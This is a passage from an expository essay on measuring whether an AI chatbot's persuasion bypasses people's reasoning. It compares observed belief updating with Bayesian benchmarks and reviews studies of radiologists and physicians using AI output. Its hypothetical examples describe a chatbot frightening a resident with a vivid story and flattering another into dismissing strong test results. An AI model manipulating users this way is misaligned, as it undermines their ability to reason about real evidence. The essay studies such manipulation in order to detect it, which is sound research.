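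The higher figure does not show that people update correctly whenever they update. Suppose a perfect Bayesian starts at 60% with a strength of 9 and sees three right answers. Their belief should rise to 64%, then 67%, then 70%. If they report only in steps of ten, they will say 60, 70 and 70. Two of those reports show no change, and the other shows a jump of 10 points when the evidence warranted about 3. Analyzing only the reports that changed therefore selects the changes that rounding exaggerated. Biswas and colleagues make a similar point, and treat the 0.95 as a description of the data rather than a rate of learning.

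It is also unclear whether participants whose reports stayed the same had learned nothing or had changed their minds by too little to bother moving the slider. There is some evidence that this kind of rounding was not the only cause. People whose reports never changed in 30 trials ended each task 29.5 points away from the AI's true accuracy on average, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else, though the two groups had started about equally far off. Rounding alone should delay changes more often than it prevents them, so it probably would not keep someone's report the same through all 30 trials. Tired or uninterested participants might well leave the slider in place that long, and they would look like extreme under-updaters.

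### How much depends on the assumed strength

For many participants, the benchmark needed an assumption about the strength S. The data contain 720 sequences of ten trials, one for each participant and task. The main version of the reanalysis estimated S from the participant's own predictions for 440 sequences and assumed a value of 10 for 216. The remaining 64 had no usable benchmark.

The assumed strength hardly changed the average result. The original study found slopes of 0.47, 0.49 and 0.49 when it assumed strengths of 5, 10 and 20. Biswas and colleagues fitted 18 models of updating to each sequence, and a flat line fitted best in 34% of sequences under all three assumptions. That share fell to 26.5% when they kept only the participants who passed the strict checks, so choosing which participants to include made more difference than the assumed strength. But these comparisons change the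 strength in only about a third of the sequences. The other two-thirds rely on people's answers to two hypothetical questions, and the comparisons do not test whether those sequences have the right strengths.

For one person the assumption can decide the verdict. Suppose a participant starts at 60%, sees the AI get nine out of ten answers right, and then reports 70%:

| Assumed strength | Warranted estimate | Share of the warranted change |
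|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 70% | 1.00 |

The same two reports imply that a person updated at half the Bayesian rate if their prior was weak, and at exactly the Bayesian rate if it was strong. An average over hundreds of people may be fairly stable, but judging whether a particular person updated too little or too much about an AI's accuracy requires a good measure of how firm that person's prior was.

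## Putting a number on the strength of what the AI said

The survey that Ana and Ben heard about had a likelihood ratio of 4 because such surveys have a known record. Most of what a chatbot says has no record to look up. Suppose it tells another resident, Grace, that the town has not replaced its pipes since 1960, that a neighboring town with equally old pipes failed its last test, and that a local doctor is worried. To calculate Grace's warranted posterior, a researcher needs two probabilities for each statement: how likely it would be to come up if the water were over the limit, and how likely if it were not. (Both also depend on whether the chatbot was picking statements to win her over, which raises problems of its own.)

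Researchers can get these probabilities in four ways:

| Source of the likelihoods | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signals of known strength | The experimenter builds the evidence and sets how often it appears when the claim is true and when it is false | Few real arguments resemble such signals |
| The participants | Each person estimates both probabilities for the evidence they saw | The conversation, or the question itself, can change the estimates |
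| Other people | A separate sample or a panel of experts rates the evidence | Ratings of quality are not probabilities, and the same rhetoric can sway the raters |
| A language model | The model estimates both probabilities for each claim in the transcript | Its estimates can be consistent and still wrong |

### Signals of known strength

Psychologists have used evidence of known strength since at least the 1960s. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, describe the classic task, in which participants see poker chips drawn from one of two bags with different color mixtures and estimate after each draw which bag the chips came from. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) used a similar online task, where a computer drew one ball from one of two boxes of red and blue balls. The share of red balls in each box and the prior probability that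 the ball came from the left box each ranged from 10% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points, giving 729 combinations. The strongest evidence a single draw could provide was a likelihood ratio of 9.

Nobody can dispute these likelihoods, but the method works only for evidence that an experimenter can manufacture. A chatbot could tell people the result of a simulated water test with a stated error rate, and the researcher would know exactly how strong that evidence was. But the chatbot would also explain the result, answer questions and perhaps describe a sick child, and those sentences have no stated error rate. If the experimenter forbids them, the study loses the part of the conversation where manipulation is most likely. The experimenter also gives participants their prior in these tasks, so the results may not carry over to beliefs that people already hold and care about.

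### Asking the participants

In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) had participants supply every number. In one experiment, 896 people imagined a man and a woman who work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They estimated the probability that each was the doctor, learned one fact, such as that the woman had performed surgery, and then estimated the probabilities again. They also estimated what percentage of female doctors and what percentage of female nurses perform surgery. The ratio of these two percentages is the person's likelihood ratio, which combines with their first estimates to give the posterior they should have reported.

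On average, people came close to this standard. Those who learned that the man had performed surgery gave an 86.4% probability that he was the doctor, and their own numbers implied 87.7%. Those who learned that the woman had performed surgery gave 78.0%, compared with an implied 72.2%. Only the second gap was statistically significant. In a later experiment with 348 people, about a pilot and air traffic control, both averages were within five points of the implied ones. Cao and colleagues also report a close match for individual participants, which matters because averages can hide errors in opposite directions.

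Many participants, though fewer than 41% in either group, answered that no nurse ever performs surgery, which makes surgery conclusive evidence. Their likelihood ratio is infinite and their warranted posterior is 100%. If such a person reports 99%, they are only one percentage point off, but the warranted change in log odds is infinite, so their updating ratio is zero, as if they had ignored the evidence. A follow-up question for people who answer 0%, like the one for extreme priors, would help.

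A more basic difficulty is that asking about likelihoods may change the posterior the researcher wants to study. Some participants estimated the likelihoods before giving their other answers and some afterwards. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, reanalyzed the surgery data and found that this order significantly affected the reported posteriors, though it had no such effect in the pilot experiment. In a persuasion study, people who estimate likelihoods first may think harder about the evidence, which could undo the manipulation before anyone measures it. People who estimate them afterwards can choose numbers that justify the posterior they just gave. Researchers could randomize the order and compare the groups, but this would only show how large the problem is.

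Vitali and Banaji also gave the task to two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 420 times each. In 99% to 100% of trials, the models' estimate of the share of nurses who perform surgery was exactly 0%, which implies a posterior of 100%. Claude's posterior was 100% in all 210 trials where the likelihood questions came first, but its median was 95% when they came last.

The method also depends on questions that people can answer. The share of nurses who perform surgery is a fact, even if few people know it. Grace could perhaps say how often doctors worry about water that turns out to be safe. It is much less clear what she should say about an argument such as "the council would never admit it".

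### Asking other people

Raters who did not take part in the conversation have no answer of their own to justify. In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025) used this approach to study workplace emails. They recruited 308 people with full-time jobs at knowledge-based organizations and removed 33 for incomplete responses, 35 for failing attention checks and 8 for giving a prior of 0% or 100%, leaving 232.

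Each participant read four email exchanges in which "Employee X" asks "Employee Y" for advice. Y was either a reliable or an unreliable source, and backed the advice either with evidence such as statistics or only with a personal opinion. People had written all the emails, but half of the participants saw them labeled "(Edited by ChatGPT)". Before and after each exchange, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely X was to follow Y's advice. A reliable source raised the change in this rating by about 21 points, and evidence raised it by about 19. The ChatGPT label lowered the change by about 7 points but did not detectably alter how much the source and the argument mattered.

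To calculate what Bayes' rule predicts, the researchers used a pilot study in which 70 other people rated the trustworthiness, expertise and argument quality of the emails from 0 to 100. The model treats these averages as the probability that the source is reliable and the probability that the argument is strong. If H is the claim that X will follow the advice, then:

P(email | H) = Σ P(email | H, strength, reliability) × P(strength) × P(reliability)

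The sum covers the four combinations of a strong or weak argument with a reliable or unreliable source. A second sum, for the case where H is false, gives the other term in the likelihood ratio. Karabelnicoff and Madsen adapted the conditional probabilities in the sums from a study by Madsen and Wong.

Suppose the ratings imply an 80% chance that an argument is strong and a 70% chance that its source is reliable. These are some made-up values for the probabilities inside the sums:

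| Argument and source | Weight | Probability of email if H is true | Probability of email if H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, reliable | 0.56 | 90% | 20% |
| Strong, unreliable | 0.24 | 60% | 40% |
| Weak, reliable | 0.14 | 60% | 40% |
| Weak, unreliable | 0.06 | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 76% | 29% |

A strong argument from a source known to be reliable would have a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Doubts about the argument's strength and the source's reliability reduce the ratio to 2.6, which lowers the warranted posterior for someone who starts at 50% from 82% to 72%.

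Converting ratings into probabilities is the weak step. A rater who gives an argument 80 out of 100 probably means it is quite good, but the model converts the rating into a four-in-five chance that the argument is strong. Researchers could avoid this by asking raters directly how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Experts might answer well when the evidence is a failed test in a neighboring town, but for many claims in persuasion studies it is hard to say who the experts would be.

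### What a good fit can hide

The predictions of Karabelnicoff and Madsen's model had an R² of 0.865 for the unlabeled emails and 0.856 for the labeled ones. R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that a straight line through the predictions accounts for. Because that line can have any slope, a high R² does not show that people updated almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. For example, people might start at 50%, read emails that warrant posteriors of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and report 35%, 45%, 55% and 65%. R² would be 1 because the reports lie exactly on a straight line, but every updating ratio would be below 0.5.

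People who ignore the evidence can also produce a high R², because both the predicted and the reported posteriors depend on the prior. Suppose four people start at 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and do not change their estimates. Bayes' rule would take them to 14%, 39%, 78% and 93%. The R² between those figures and their unchanged reports is 0.99, while their updating ratio is 0. Grether's regression would reveal both problems, since it estimates how much weight people gave the evidence.

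The participants were also predicting what X would do, not changing their own minds about the advice. A person can think advice is terrible and still expect a colleague to take it. This difference is especially important for manipulation. If Y flatters or threatens X, an observer should think X is more likely to give in, and that change would be consistent with a Bayesian benchmark. But the same flattery should do almost nothing to convince X that the advice is good. So this design can show how people weigh sources and arguments when they predict someone else's behavior, but not whether an email bypassed anyone's reasoning.

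Asking outside judges only for the likelihoods, and leaving the calculation to the researcher, seems safer than asking them whether a change of mind was reasonable. The main finding of Cao and colleagues suggests that judges who dislike a conclusion may call the reasoning behind it bad. They told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and that someone had concluded that the man was more likely to be a doctor. Participants rated the accuracy of this conclusion 2.3 out of 7 on average. But most doctors are men and some nurses perform surgery, so the conclusion follows from Bayes' rule. In a later experiment, participants judged a man more likely than a woman to be a pilot on the same evidence, and then criticized the person who had reasoned in the same way about doctors.

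### Splitting a conversation into claims

Raters who read a chatbot's full messages may be swayed by the same flattery and alarm that swayed the participants. They would then overrate the evidence, and manipulated participants would look more reasonable than they were. One remedy is to show raters only the factual claims, which requires extracting them from the messages.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* includes a procedure that could help measure the strength of each AI message. Its framework, PersuasionTrace, collects belief ratings after every message from the AI, so researchers can match each shift to the message before it. In one analysis of 84 participants, 44 hardly changed their beliefs, while the other 40 tended to shift a lot early on and then drift partway back.

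The researchers used these data to evaluate a simulated participant. A language model splits each message into separate claims and scores each claim for its direction, the beliefs it bears on, and its use of logic, emotion and authority. The scores are the inputs to a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which a change to one affects the probabilities of the others. For example, a claim about short videos might strengthen the belief that they reduce attention span, which in turn strengthens the belief that social media makes people stupid.

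The Bayesian simulator imitates people fairly well. A language model acting as judge gave its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for an ordinary language model playing the same role. The simulator's beliefs also shifted more when the persuader gave real arguments than when the persuader merely repeated that the statement was true or false, whereas the ordinary model's beliefs shifted more in response to repetition.

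However, the simulator is meant to imitate what people believe after a message, not to calculate what they should believe. The weight it gives to evidence depends on the rhetoric, and each simulated person is susceptible to logic, emotion or authority. An emotional message therefore has more effect on a person susceptible to emotion, which is right for an imitation. Suppose a chatbot raises Grace's confidence in a claim from 30% to 70% by frightening her, without giving her any evidence. A perfect simulation of Grace would also go to 70%, so a researcher who used it as a benchmark would find nothing wrong. Making the simulator more accurate would make it worse at detecting manipulation. The researchers do not offer it as a standard of correct belief, and point out that most of the statements in their study are subjective and have no correct belief to compare with.

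Splitting messages into claims is still useful if the likelihoods come from a source other than the simulator's own scores. Those scores describe how strongly a claim supports the persuader's side, but a likelihood ratio also depends on how often people would hear the claim if that side were wrong.

### Five arguments or one

We can multiply the claims' likelihood ratios together only if the claims are independent, meaning that once we know whether the water is over the limit, hearing one claim does not make us any more or less likely to hear another. Suppose the chatbot gives Grace five arguments with a likelihood ratio of 2 each. Their combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32, if they are independent, but only 2 if all five restate the same study.

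| | Combined likelihood ratio | Warranted posterior | Updating ratio if Grace reports 97% | Updating ratio if Grace reports 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent arguments | 32 | 97% | 1 | 0.2 |
| One study restated five times | 2 | 67% | 5 | 1 |

Grace could therefore be a perfect Bayesian or an extreme over-updater on the same two reports, depending on where the arguments came from. Most real conversations probably fall somewhere in between. The general rule is to multiply by what each argument adds to the ones before it:

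combined ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second given the first × ratio of the third given the first two × …

A pure restatement has a ratio of 1. If each of the last four arguments has a ratio of 1.2 given the earlier ones, the combined ratio is about 4.1 and the warranted posterior is 81%. Raters can estimate these ratios only if they see the arguments in order and know which ones share a source.

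*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which estimates how likely AI systems are to be conscious, shows how hard it is to handle overlapping evidence. Its model treats related indicators of consciousness as independent once the feature they point to is fixed. The researchers call this unrealistic and warn that it risks double-counting evidence. They cite Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. But modeling the overlaps directly would require many more likelihoods, which are difficult to specify, and would increase the risk of overfitting. They think the model's structure somewhat reduces the risk of double-counting, because overlapping indicators can affect the conclusion only through a feature they share.

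Grace's case shows why this helps. Suppose a study would find old lead pipes in 80% of towns that are over the limit and 40% of towns that are not, so finding them has a likelihood ratio of 2. Grace has not read the study, only news reports that each double the odds that it really found such pipes. One report then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for the claim about the water. Five reports, treated as independent, have a combined ratio of about 1.9. Some double-counting remains if the reporters copied from each other, but the combined ratio cannot exceed the study's ratio of 2, however many reports there are.

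People often fail to make this kind of correction. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* defines correlation neglect as updating on each piece of evidence as if it were independent of the rest. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) cites three experimental papers that document it, by Eyster and Weizsäcker (2010), Rubinstein and Salant (2016), and Enke and Zimmermann (2019). It also offers a possible explanation in the form of a model in which people neglect correlations when they do not reason through hypothetical cases, such as what the other reports would be worth if the study were wrong.

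Evidence can also overlap with what a person already knew. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who combines her own information with an AI's and wrongly treats the two as independent, so she takes agreement as confirmation. If Grace's prior already reflects a newspaper article and the chatbot only repeats it, no change is warranted. To check for this overlap, a researcher would have to ask Grace what she had heard before the conversation. Costello and colleagues had participants write down their reasons for believing a theory, and similar questions could show which of the chatbot's points were new to them.

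A researcher who multiplies likelihood ratios without checking for overlap makes the same mistake as a participant with correlation neglect. The two mistakes cancel out in the updating ratio, so a chatbot could take someone from 50% to 97% by presenting one study in five versions, and the person's ratio would be exactly 1.

### Language models as judges

A long conversation can contain dozens of claims, and people would take a long time to rate what each one adds to the others. A language model could do it in minutes, but it is less certain that its ratings would be good.

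Atwell and colleagues measured how far models' posteriors were from the ones implied by their own priors and likelihoods. When the question included no one else's opinion, the typical error was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 45 for Mistral 7B, a small open model. GPT-4o-mini's error rose from 20 points to 42 when they asked how many times out of ten it would predict an outcome, instead of asking for a probability.

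GPT-4o-mini's answers also moved toward an outcome when the question mentioned that another person expected it. Transcripts of persuasion experiments are full of participants' opinions, so it would be sensible to show a judge only the chatbot's claims. A researcher could also ask the judge only for likelihoods and apply Bayes' rule separately, which would keep the judge's mistakes in combining numbers out of the benchmark. But when a model's answers are inconsistent with each other, at least one is wrong, and it may be a likelihood.

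Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on evidence of known strength. In one task, the models saw 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next flip after each one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the formula for beliefs about rates applies with a prior of 50% and a strength of 2, so the correct probability of heads after six heads in eight flips is 70%. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%. If models make similar errors when they estimate likelihoods, using a small model as a judge would make participants seem to update too much, and using a larger one would make them seem to update too little.

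*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that larger and more capable models update more coherently. This need not conflict with the coin results, because the two papers measured different things. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses Imran and colleagues' coherence score, calculating it as the correlation between a model's updates and the Bayesian ones. Like R², a correlation doesn't detect updates that are too large or too small by a constant factor, so a model that always moved twice as far as it should would get a perfect score.

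Taking part in a conversation can make a model a worse judge of it. In another task from Samanta and colleagues, models judged whether the person who wrote a post about a social conflict was in the wrong. The models were more favorable to the poster when they talked with that person than when they only read the same evidence. The chatbot that did the persuading is therefore a poor choice of judge. Long conversations may also be a problem, since *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that models' updating became less Bayesian over extended interactions. But a judge that sees only one claim cannot tell whether it repeats part of an earlier one. A reasonable compromise would be to start a new chat for each claim and include a short list of the earlier claims.

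Newer models have largely overcome the problems with calculation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented classes of proteins and experiments to tell them apart, with randomly chosen probabilities, so that models could not rely on facts from training. Models that answered without step-by-step reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule, but modern reasoning models calculated the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. Incoherence is therefore no longer a strong objection to using a language model as a judge.

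Getting the likelihoods right is harder. In the protein task, they followed from probabilities that the researchers had set. A judge of persuasion has to estimate its own, and its estimates can be coherent but wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero, although nurses do carry out some procedures, such as removing skin cancers. Asking a model for an overall verdict wouldn't help either. Both models shared people's bias against the person who concluded that the man was more likely to be a doctor, and Claude gave that conclusion the lowest possible accuracy rating in 99.6% of trials.

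Researchers could test a judge on evidence whose true likelihoods are known. For example, they could ask the judge how often a survey like Ana's comes out positive in towns with too much lead and in towns without, and compare the answers with the true figures of 80% and 20%. Good results on many such questions would be a reason to trust the judge on similar evidence, but a much weaker reason to trust the judge on a claim like "the council would never admit it". For claims like that, researchers could at least collect estimates from several models and people, and calculate the updating ratio from the lowest and the highest. If Grace over-updated even by the highest estimate, the finding would not depend on which judge was right.

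## Over-updating and under-updating as signs of bypassed reasoning

Even if Grace over-updated by the highest estimate of how strong the chatbot's evidence was, manipulation would be only one possible explanation. Anyone who treats over-updating or under-updating as a sign of bypassed reasoning relies on an argument like this:

1. When people reason about evidence, the amount by which their beliefs change tracks the strength of the evidence.
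2. This person's change of belief did not track the strength of the evidence.
3. The AI's conduct explains the mismatch.
4. Therefore, the AI's influence went around the person's reasoning.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, even if all three premises are true. Dev reasoned soundly and still missed the outside benchmark, because the chatbot gave him a false error rate for the survey. So the argument gives at most a reason for suspicion, and the strength of that reason depends on how well each premise holds up.

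### Three residents

Hana, Iris and Jamal also start out 30% confident that the town's water is over the limit. The chatbot tells Hana about a girl in a nearby town with equally old pipes, and describes her months in the hospital in detail. Suppose people hear such stories 1.22 times as often in towns whose water is over the limit as in other towns. The story warrants a rise to 34%, but Hana reports 60%. Her updating ratio is 6.3.

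Fear is a plausible explanation. But Hana may simply think that a poisoned child in a similar town is strong evidence, and she might have thought the same after reading the bare facts in a newspaper. To tell whether the chatbot's manner made the difference, we would need to know what she would have believed without it.

Iris sees test results with a likelihood ratio of 9, which warrant a rise in her belief from 30% to 79%. The chatbot adds that an independent thinker like her won't let a table of numbers frighten her, and she reports 35%, so her updating ratio is 0.1. The chatbot stopped her from changing her mind, but an experimenter who looked only at the five-point shift would conclude that it had hardly influenced her. If the chatbot had instead told her, truthfully, that a company selling water filters paid for the tests, she would have had a reason to discount them, and the warranted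 change would have been smaller.

Jamal gets the same table without any flattery. He reads it after a night shift, skims past the important rows and also reports 35%. His updating ratio is the same as Iris's, but the chatbot did nothing to cause it. It is also debatable whether he misjudged the evidence at all, since he hardly took it in. A researcher could distinguish him from Iris by asking both of them what the table showed. (If the chatbot had buried the table in a very long message because tired people skim, its conduct would explain Jamal's mistake after all.)

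### Misjudging evidence without a persuader

The claim that reasoning makes people's beliefs change in line with the strength of evidence is easiest to test when nobody is trying to persuade them. Augenblick and colleagues did this with their two decks of cards. In the main analysis, 500 people who had passed an attention check each saw 12 draws. Most draws came from mirrored decks, where a spade was as strong evidence for one deck as a diamond was for the other. For these draws the researchers used 16 strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios from 1.02 to about 20. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, so the exact ratio was hard to work out in one's head. Accurate answers improved people's chance of a large bonus.

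Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but on average they over-inferred from weak evidence and under-inferred from strong evidence. A simple curve fits the averages well:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Converted back into likelihood ratios, the curve gives these results for someone who starts at 50%:

| True likelihood ratio | Treated as | Warranted posterior | Typical posterior | Updating ratio |
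|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 | 51% | 52% | 1.8 |
| 1.22 | 1.30 | 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 90% | 83% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

An ordinary person judging decks of cards appears to over-update when the evidence warrants a posterior below about 64% and to under-update when it warrants a higher one. But when people could see that the cards carried no evidence, because both decks had the same mix of suits, 96% of answers were exactly 50%.

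The pattern also appeared outside the original task. In a second card experiment with another 500 people, the prior was a half, a third or a quarter, and people still overweighted weak evidence and underweighted strong evidence. In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning before and after events such as a made shot. A basket that gives a team the lead is weak evidence about the result in the first quarter and strong evidence in the fourth. Compared with an outside estimate based on data, the fans overreacted on average in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth. (The same economists also found this pattern in betting and financial markets.)

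Their explanation weakens the case for using misupdating as a sign of bypassed reasoning. People usually know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. If they know their estimate is rough, it makes sense to adjust it toward a moderate strength, which leads them to overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. In one version of the model, people apply Bayes' rule perfectly to their own rough estimates and still produce the whole pattern. Their updating ratios differ from 1 because of how they reason under uncertainty, even though nothing has bypassed their reasoning.

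A weaker version of the premise still holds, because the average strength people perceived rose with the true strength of the evidence, though not in full proportion. More careful thinking also seems to bring people's responses to evidence closer to proportion. Augenblick and colleagues gave participants a three-question test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. Participants who got all three right put 0.52 less weight on weak evidence and 0.15 more on strong evidence than those who got none right. Participants also improved with practice over the 12 rounds, mostly by reacting less to weak evidence.

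The error also affected which evidence people wanted. In another part of the experiment, they could pay to see up to three cards. When each card was such weak evidence that buying none was best, most people bought at least one. When the cards were strong enough evidence that buying three was best, 81% bought fewer. If people behave similarly with chatbots, some will ask for another story when they should ask for data.

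### Conservatism, extremeness and sample size

For a long time, psychologists thought that people nearly always update too little. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, reported three experiments in which people usually changed their probability estimates by less than Bayes' theorem prescribes, which is called conservatism. Conservatism did not depend on the prior or the amount of data, but it was milder when each piece of data was less informative. That fits later results, in which conservatism shrinks as the evidence weakens, until people update too much.

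Earlier researchers had little chance to see the reversal. Augenblick and colleagues point to a survey of 21 papers on this kind of task. In the experiments where people received a single piece of evidence, its likelihood ratio was never below 1.5. Over-updating was therefore rare in the laboratory partly because few researchers had tested weak evidence. Much of what a chatbot says in an ordinary conversation is probably weaker evidence than those experiments used.

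Griffin and Tversky's influential explanation, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), is that people pay too much attention to how extreme information is and too little to how statistically reliable it is. This summary comes from *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001).

Suppose 60% of taps give a high reading in towns that are over the limit and 40% do in other towns. Each high reading then multiplies the odds that a town is over the limit by 1.5, and each low reading divides them by 1.5. A test of five taps finds four high readings, and a test of 50 taps finds 30. The small test has a likelihood ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4, while the large one has a ratio of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Someone who goes by the percentages will be more impressed by the small test, because 80% of its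 readings were high, compared with 60% in the large test. That person over-updates on the small test, under-updates on the large one, and ranks them in the wrong order.

Hana's story about a sick girl is an extreme case with a sample of one, so we should expect some over-updating however the chatbot tells it. A long list of undramatic facts should cause under-updating. In the card experiment, people reacted less to three cards than to one card as strong as the three combined, and a conversation can contain dozens of separate points.

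Whether people over-update or under-update also depends on the question. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, compared two tasks that used the same information. People underreacted when they inferred the underlying state, but overreacted when they forecast what would happen next. "Is the town's water over the limit?" is a question about a state, while "Will next March's test find too much lead?" calls for a forecast, so the second may make people look more like over-updaters. Complexity probably has a similar effect. In the model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024), limited attention and imprecise processing lead people to overreact when the environment is complex, and a conversation with a chatbot is far more complex than a card from a deck.

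### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

Like amateurs doing unfamiliar puzzles, professionals make large errors with AI output in their own field, even when the AI only displays a result and doesn't argue for it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Beforehand, they learned how the AI had performed in earlier research and saw its output for 50 example patients.

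The experiment had three designs. In one, each radiologist worked under all four conditions with different patients. In another, radiologists read the same patients' X-rays under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. In the third, they read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it. The researchers used the last two designs to study belief updating, since there they could compare the same radiologist's beliefs about the same patient with and without the AI's prediction.

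The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists. Access to its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Access improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a version of Grether's regression. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own assessment a weight of 0.88, where Bayes' rule requires 1 for both. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

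The two errors together can move a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30%. On its own, the AI's estimate is evidence for the condition, since 30% is well above 10%, and its likelihood ratio is about 3.9. But that estimate probably reflects the same shadow, weighted less heavily, so the correct probability given both readings might be about a third. With the weights of 0.26 and 0.88, a radiologist who treats the readings as independent moves up to 50%. The updating ratio is about −1.4, which would look suspicious in a persuasion study even though the AI only displayed a number.

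The radiologists made the same kind of error. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average after seeing it, whereas Bayesian updating would have lowered them. The size of the errors is less certain than in the card experiment, because the researchers had to estimate the benchmark from the data. With a model that fully accounts for the overlap between the readings, the estimated weight on the AI is 0.53, but that model fits the data worse. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists broke Bayes' rule or applied it correctly to a mistaken idea of how the AI works.

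### Physicians with an AI tool and a familiar test

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) had the advantage of knowing the exact likelihoods. They gave 372 primary care physicians in Denmark six written cases of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of an infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then saw a test result and answered again. The study randomly assigned each physician to see results from either a dipstick (a common urine test) or a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical records.

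The researchers told both groups that the test detects 80% of infections and correctly clears 60% of patients without one. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80/40, or 2, and a negative result has one of 20/60, or a third. The negative result is the stronger evidence, since it divides the odds by three while the positive one only doubles them. The physicians gave the results these weights:

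| Source of the result | Weight on a positive result | Weight on a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Dipstick | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| AI tool | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The physicians updated close to Bayes' rule on dipstick results, but they acted as if a positive result from the AI tool multiplied the odds by about 1.8 and a negative one divided them by about 1.8, even though the negative result was stronger evidence. This was partly because some physicians largely ignored the tool. About 34% of those who saw AI results hardly changed their estimates in most of the cases, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results. But physicians who used the AI tool also gave too little weight to its negative results.

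These errors affected treatment. After a negative result, physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription if the result came from the AI. In a second part of the study, physicians saw a dipstick result and an AI result together. Some read on every screen that the AI result already incorporated the dipstick result, but they changed their estimates about as much as physicians who had learned that the two results were independent. By Bayes' rule, they should have changed them 7.3 points less.

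The dipstick group shows that physicians can use evidence of exactly this strength, so the source made the difference. Huang and colleagues think medical training partly explains this, because physicians learn that a negative dipstick helps to rule out an infection but have no such rule for a new AI tool. Many of those who ignored the tool also said they distrusted it. Neither explanation involves manipulation, though a researcher who had seen only the weight of 0.55 might have wondered what the AI did to make physicians disregard good evidence.

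The dipstick results also show that researchers cannot assume a correction from the card experiment applies elsewhere. That experiment's curve would predict weights of about 0.96 for the positive result and 0.86 for the negative one, both lower than the physicians' actual weights. People seem to judge familiar evidence better than unfamiliar evidence, so researchers have to measure the size of ordinary errors in the situation they are studying.

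### Comparing with neutral delivery

Defenders of the argument can reply by changing the standard of comparison. The suspicious sign would then be misupdating beyond what happens when the same evidence arrives neutrally. In an experiment, a chatbot could give two randomly chosen groups the same facts in the same order, and add flattery or alarm for only one of them. Both groups would have to get the evidence from the same AI, since physicians treated identical evidence differently when its source changed. The measure would be:

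difference from neutral = average change with the tactic − average change with neutral delivery

Here are invented results, in base-2 log odds, for residents who start at 30%. The figures for neutral delivery follow the curve from the card experiment, purely for illustration.

| What the chatbot did | Warranted posterior | After neutral delivery | After the chatbot's version | Excess over Bayes' rule | Difference from neutral |
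|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the story about the girl plainly | 34% | 36% | 36% | +0.1 bits | 0 |
| Told the story in frightening detail | 34% | 36% | 60% | +1.5 bits | +1.4 bits |
| Flattered people into doubting the test results | 79% | 68% | 35% | −2.8 bits | −2.0 bits |
| Added alarm to a survey with a likelihood ratio of 4 | 63% | 57% | 63% | 0 | +0.4 bits |

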